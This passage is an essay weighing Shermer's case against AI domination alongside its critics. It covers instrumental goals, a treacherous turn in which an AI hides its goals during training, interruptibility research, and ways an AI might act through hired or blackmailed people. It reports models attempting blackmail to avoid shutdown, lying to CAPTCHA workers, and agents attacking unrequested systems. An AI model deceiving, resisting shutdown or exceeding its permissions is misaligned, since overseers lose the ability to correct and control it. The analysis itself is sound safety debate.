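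Chorost assumes in his fourth step that people stay in charge, so that step cannot be used to show that they will. If a machine had power over people, they could not teach it to behave by threatening to punish it, just as a tyrant's subjects cannot teach him. Graves also suggests that experience with children is a misleading guide to teaching machines, because evolution has already shaped children to live with other people.

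His argument has a gap of its own, because he assumes the system seeks reward for its own sake. Reward might only shape the system during training and leave it with some other goal. That goal need not be bad, but the trainer would still have to find out what it was, and Graves explains why good behaviour in training might not reveal it. A program that has learned to recognize cats from photographs may or may not count a cartoon cat, since a rule that includes cartoons and a rule that excludes them both fit every photograph it has seen.

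Chorost's article has an odder problem. He thinks today's computers have no feelings because their surroundings are too simple, and he suggests producing feelings by putting robots in a "lethally complex" environment that kills off the ineffective ones and lets the others copy themselves. Pinker attributes the human wish to dominate to this kind of competition. Anyone who accepts Shermer's third argument should therefore worry that the method behind the fourth might produce robots that want to dominate.

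### Whether goals come with intelligence

Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom's side warns that a brilliant machine might therefore care only about paperclips, while Pinker is reassured that it need not care about power. Both conclusions follow from the thesis, so choosing between them requires knowing which goals people will put into machines and whether those goals make power useful.

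Cegłowski rejects the thesis altogether. In the talk, on his website Idle Words, he says that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what intelligence is. He expects a real paperclip maximizer to spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online. He also describes a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. Intelligence did not make the roommate ambitious, and Cegłowski sees no reason why it should make a machine ambitious.

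In MIRI's response, Graves compares a paperclip maximizer to a corporation that tries to maximize its net present value. The goal is simple, but pursuing it takes complex planning. If a machine judges plans only by the expected number of paperclips, it will build a factory rather than write a poem, however well somebody argues for the poem. This shows that a complex mind can have a simple goal, but Cegłowski had said this was unlikely, not impossible, so Graves has not quite answered him. A corporation is also an awkward example, because the people in it have many other motives. Graves's better point is that complicated goals are not necessarily humane, so a machine with a rich inner life could still have no interest in people.

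On the roommate example, Graves concedes that humans are not maximizers, and he takes this as a sign that engineers may be able to build powerful machines with limited ambitions. He doubts that this will happen by default, because maximizing is easier to specify than laziness and a machine that only plays *World of Warcraft* would make no money. The roommate is good evidence that intelligence does not force anyone to conquer the galaxy, but weaker evidence about a product that a company designs to finish its work.

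### Shermer's later version

When Shermer restated his case in Skeptic in 2024, he began by arguing that brains are slow and small, so natural selection gave people emotions such as fear, anger and disgust as shortcuts that make them react in time. In his view, AIs will not need them. This theory is plausible, but it undermines his claim, two paragraphs later, that an AI without feelings could not want anything. If emotions substitute for calculation, a machine that can do the calculation should be able to pursue a goal without them.

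He then asks why an AI that did develop moral emotions would not also develop reciprocity, cooperativeness and even altruism. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's image of an "escalator of reason", which Chorost had explained with a tribe sharing nuts. If I say I should have more nuts than you, you will ask why, and "because" is not a good enough answer. Once people have to give reasons, they find it hard to stop at reasons that favour themselves, and over the centuries their morality improves.

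The escalator may describe human history well, but it applies only to beings that already care about fairness or depend on one another. Chorost relies on dependence when he says that AIs will have to bargain for goods in an economy that humans dominate, but a superintelligence might not have to bargain for long. The escalator is also hard to reconcile with Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence, which Shermer uses in the same list. If Pinker is right, better reasoning alone will not give a machine better goals.

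Shermer also adds Pinker's argument that disaster scenarios are self-contradictory because they require an AI clever enough to rewire brains yet so stupid that it wrecks the world through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker expanded on this in his 2019 essay, arguing that intelligence itself includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so engineers could not forget to install these abilities.

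Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a very capable AI would understand its orders. They worry that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know." A good tax lawyer understands what parliament intended and uses that knowledge to find a loophole. Likewise, a machine could know that people wanted one strawberry on a plate without any disruption, and still choose the plan that scored highest on the measure they gave it.

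Pinker's objection has some force against the older examples. In 2017 Graves worried about how to write a goal in code and patch a thousand loopholes by hand, whereas people now give language models instructions in ordinary English, and the models usually grasp what people mean. A trainer who wants a machine to follow the intention behind an order at least has one that can represent that intention, but still has to make it act on the intention reliably. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximizer.

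### What trained models have done

In August 2026 Shermer put the question about power to Robert Wright, who wrote *The God Test*, on his podcast. According to Skeptic's summary of the episode, Wright thinks deep learning resembles evolution because neural networks find solutions for themselves and sometimes recreate abilities that natural selection built into brains. Shermer asked much the same thing in November, when Pinker was his guest in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

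Wright's comparison matters because Pinker's argument depends on machines not going through anything like natural selection. On another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* (2026), Wright discussed whether training and then market competition between models might reward agents that are deceptive, or honest only when honesty benefits them. Training differs importantly from evolution because it rewards whatever the trainers score, not survival or reproduction. But a model can acquire a trait that programmers did not deliberately include, so the third step of Shermer's argument about dominance can no longer be assumed.

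Wright's book gives examples of models doing things that nobody asked for. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *The God Test*, which found the book intriguing but unconvincing, they include Anthropic's Claude attempting blackmail to avoid a shutdown and OpenAI's GPT-4 persuading people online that it was not a robot so that they would solve CAPTCHA puzzles for it. The CAPTCHA case is a small, clear example of an instrumental goal, since the lie helped with the task and the model did not need to enjoy lying.

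A few such cases do not establish a general law. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises the idea that AIs with very different goals will seek the same means, such as power and resources. Arepo argues that the idea is too vague to have made real predictions and that, on its best reading, it describes AI behaviour poorly. Arepo admits to not being an expert, but the complaint is partly fair. Knowing that resources are useful for almost any goal is not enough to predict how hard a particular model will try to get them, or whether it will try at all.

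Today's language models do not much resemble the maximizers in Graves's examples. Their makers do not give them a single formula for scoring every plan, and a model normally stops when it finishes a small task. But Graves was right that training can leave a model with aims its makers did not choose, and that training examples do not fully determine how it will behave in other situations.

How much this matters depends on how closely a machine's goals have to match ours. Torres compares human values to a telephone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly still doesn't reach the right person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The telephone comparison works only if most errors are fatal, and Torres's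 own example of a self-driving car seems to favour Carlsmith. A car with the single goal of reaching the airport quickly might run somebody over, but one that had learned every rule except not to cut across farm fields would be only a nuisance.

The errors may also be hard to find if an AI understands how training works. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could behave well during training so that the training would not change them. Punishment of the kind Chorost had in mind might then teach it only to hide its goals.

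## Whether there would be time to notice and switch it off

Shermer's second argument and his conclusion are both about time. He thinks AI develops so gradually that people could catch a dangerous machine and stop it. The column gives this one paragraph and a closing sentence, but the reasoning depends on five claims:

1. AI advances slowly.
2. People would notice a danger before it was too late to act.
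3. They would then choose to stop.
4. The off switch would work.
5. Engineers can therefore add safety measures along the way.

At the other extreme, Shermer quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people will have lost by the time they finish thinking "I should do something". That warning assumes a machine that already thinks far faster than a person. It does not cover the years engineers would spend building one, which Shermer is relying on.

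### How fast AI advances

In the column, Ng compares the fear of AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars" before anyone has set foot there. The comparison makes the problem sound both distant and slow to develop, since a Martian colony would take generations to become overcrowded and everyone in it would see this coming. It does not show that AI would develop in the same way.

Shermer's evidence is that AI had fallen behind people's predictions. But a technology can fall short of forecasts and still advance quickly, and his opponents did not claim that AGI was close. In Skeptic, Graves cited a 2013 survey of leading AI researchers. Their median estimates gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050, and a 50 percent chance of greatly surpassing every human in most professions within 30 years after that. Graves's own estimate was 15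 to 50 years or more, which meant 2032 to 2067 or later. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the final stage of progress would also be slow.

Cegłowski gives several reasons to think there would be time in his talk on Idle Words. Even the cleverest people start life helpless and need years of contact with the world. An AI might learn faster, but real events take seconds or longer, and its first teachers would be human. Among animals, childhood gets longer as intelligence increases, so he expects people to be looking after an immature AI for decades.

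In MIRI's response, Graves answers that a machine can learn from many lives at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has seen 100,000. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people every 3.6 hours. A year contains roughly 2,400 such periods, so a system trained on a year of the service's data would get the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of practice. The arithmetic is right, but a system would learn less from records than from practice, because records do not show what would have happened if the doctor had tried something else. Language models have since supported Graves's main point, because they learned from text that people had already written, without needing a long childhood.

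Cegłowski also doubts that an AI could redesign itself. He argues that he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and keep operating on it until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected. He suspects the same is true of AI. The successful systems of 2016 were fairly simple networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and he saw no way to improve them except by training them on more data.

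Graves replied that an AI that finds a more efficient way to do its arithmetic can patch itself and restart, whereas a person who invents a better neuron cannot install it. He was less sure about data and said Cegłowski might be right, but that safety research was worth starting even if AGI was not imminent.

Torres made the more general point that, unlike cars, AIs can build better versions of themselves. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, including itself, and each gain helps produce the next. Torres thought it could cause an exponential rise in intelligence, but said nobody knew how likely this was.

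Whether such a loop runs away depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and every improvement doubles the speed of AI research:

- If each improvement needs the same amount of work, they take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the whole endless series fits into two years.
- If each needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes a year.
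- If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is speeding up the research.

Physical limits would stop the first case well before the end of the series. Torres's comparison with cars shows that AI can have a loop of this kind, but it doesn't show which case applies.

### The pace in 2026

The claim of slow progress has held up poorly since 2017. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. According to the letter, those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

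Some of the signatories added personal comments. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, had worked in AI for a decade and wrote that progress kept surprising people no matter how often they revised their predictions. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI recalled that AI was making breakthroughs in mathematics only four years after people first experienced an AI that could understand language.

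Somebody who thought progress was slow would have had little reason to sign, so the signatories are not a random sample. But Shermer's evidence was that AI kept falling behind predictions, and these specialists describe progress that was faster than predicted.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the loop Torres described has begun. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

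A few months is too short a time to show whether such an acceleration will last. The July letter's signatories were more cautious, writing that it is hard to predict exactly how much automated research will speed up progress, so it is unclear which of the three cases above applies.

Shermer's argument depends on there being enough time between steps in AI progress to notice a problem and switch the system off. He could still say that the steps are small, but small steps can follow each other quickly.

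### Noticing the danger

In reply to Musk and Hawking, Schmidt asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would then turn the computers off. Shermer wrote in his 2024 essay for Skeptic that Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would come with "road signs" and leave people time to take control.

Bostrom used the phrase "treacherous turn" for a machine that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people only once it is strong enough to win. Such a machine would try to hide the warning signs. Shermer describes the turn as one "toward the dark side", which leaves out the concealment. Gary Baney, a reader who commented on the column, suggested that a machine might hide its "consciousness" because it knew how people would react.

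Shermer could reasonably reply that the first machines to try deceiving people will probably not be very good at it, so people should catch some of them. Less subtle warnings have already appeared. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei gives the incident as his other reason for wanting to slow down. But people can't tell from clumsy misbehavior how soon machines will become competent at it.

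Graves argues in Skeptic that the better a machine becomes at making decisions, the more its owners gain by removing people from the process. Graves adds that oversight gets harder and more expensive, and that the machine's plans may eventually be too complicated for anyone to check.

### Choosing to stop

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the clearest test of Schmidt's assumption. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, both signed it. The signatories warn that once AI research is automated, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.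 They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The letter supports half of what Schmidt assumed. People close to the machines did notice a danger, but they also said it would be hard to stop unless others did too. Schmidt imagined a decision about particular computers, whereas these companies fear falling behind any rival that carries on. A company unwilling to slow its research might still unplug a machine that was plainly attacking people, but the decision would be harder if the machine were profitable and only possibly dangerous.

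Amodei's September essay proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

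Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law, but argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to stay in front.

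So far the results are mostly promises. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and board oversight among them. The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In early December 2026 Amodei's speed limit was still a proposal.

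### What the red button does

Shermer writes that DeepMind had developed a "big red button" for people to push during an attempted AI takeover. The research behind it, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), has the more modest aim of finding how an operator can interrupt a machine that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, the outdoor job is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. In the same way, a robot might learn to disable its button.

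Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporary control over the robot's behaviour and want the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Q-learning values a new situation by the best action available there, while Sarsa values it by the action the robot actually takes next.

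Suppose the best next action is worth 1, and the operator forces the robot to take one worth 0. Q-learning still values the situation at 1, so the robot does not learn to avoid it, whereas Sarsa values it at 0 and the robot learns to stay away. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa can be made so if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen. They also proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. That result was a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down.

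The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the robot be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The button must also fail occasionally, because constant interruptions could stop the robot from exploring enough to learn its task. One schedule in the paper allows a press to fail up to 10 percent of the time after 100 visits to a situation, and up to 1 percent after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the right rewards, which Graves considered one of the hardest parts of alignment.

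Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm could be adapted so easily, and mentioned policy search, which adjusts the machine's behaviour directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy gradient, one such method, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes fix it. This matters because companies commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also left scheduled interruptions as an open problem. For example, a robot that shuts down at 2 am every night should prepare for the shutdown without trying to prevent it.

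MIRI welcomed the paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction. The paper describes a way to remove one reason a machine might learn to resist its off switch, but it does not show that the switch would work against a machine that understood it and had found a way around it. In tests, some current models have tried to avoid being shut down, so the problem is no longer purely theoretical.

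### Cats and emus

Even if the off switch failed, Cegłowski thinks people might still defeat a hostile AI. He writes on Idle Words that Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. A new AI would also have no body, so it would have to persuade people to do things for it. Einstein could use his body, but he would have needed brute force to get the cat into the carrier, and the cat could have fought hard. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed.

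Graves replies for MIRI that an internet connection is enough for an AI to act in the world. It could trade shares, rent computers, send emails and hire somebody to put a cat in a carrier. People are also easier to persuade, pay or blackmail than cats. As for the emus, he argues that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

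The rats are still here, so Graves's example does not show that the cleverer side always wins completely. But the emus' survival is not very reassuring either, because people run Australia. If humanity ended up permanently in the emus' position, that could count as an existential catastrophe even though we had survived.

Cegłowski's better argument is that power belongs to civilizations more than to individual minds. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making chips again. Graves answers that a server farm could hold villages of Einsteins, who could copy themselves and share every new skill at once. That would solve the shortage of designers, but the AI would still lack mines and factories. It would at first depend on people for those, which would give people some leverage if they knew they needed to use it.

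### Seat belts and space probes

Shermer's last claim is that engineers can add safety as they go. His 2024 essay in Skeptic uses cars as the model, listing many improvements since the 1950s, including seat belts, air bags and automatic emergency braking. Cars did become safer this way, but engineers could learn from each crash because it killed a few people at most, and everyone else was still alive to make later models safer.

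Cegłowski has less faith in engineers than Shermer does. He says people can't even build a secure webcam. He also cites Ethereum, a project to write contracts as computer code, where somebody exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Graves agrees that nobody should count on getting everything right the first time. He suggests building systems that pursue limited tasks and can tolerate mistakes.

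He also wants the work to start early, and his main example in Skeptic is the programming language C. Its developers chose an efficient way of storing text that did not prevent a program from writing past the end of the space set aside for it. Programmers have been patching the resulting security holes ever since. Graves fears the same outcome if companies make AI as capable as possible before they work on making it safe. They might then have to start again with a different design.

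Graves compares alignment with three other kinds of engineering. In computer security, a flaw that would rarely cause trouble by chance becomes serious once an intelligent opponent is looking for it. In a rocket, extreme pressure and heat can turn a small defect into an explosion, and he expects safety measures designed for weak AI to fail under similar strain as the systems become more capable. Engineers can't reach a space probe after launch, and they can patch its software only if its antenna and the program that installs patches still work. An off switch has the same weakness, since it works only if the machine still accepts correction.

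Graves conceded that work started early is less well informed, because researchers know less about what AGI will look like, but he thought the problems he described were general enough to apply to many designs. Amodei takes this drawback more seriously. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

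That is an argument against slowing down early, but Graves was asking for early research, and Amodei himself was working on AI's risks by 2016. The work on interruption shows both the value and the limits of early research. Orseau and Armstrong defined the problem precisely years before it became a practical one, but their firmest results are for algorithms that companies do not generally use to train today's language models.
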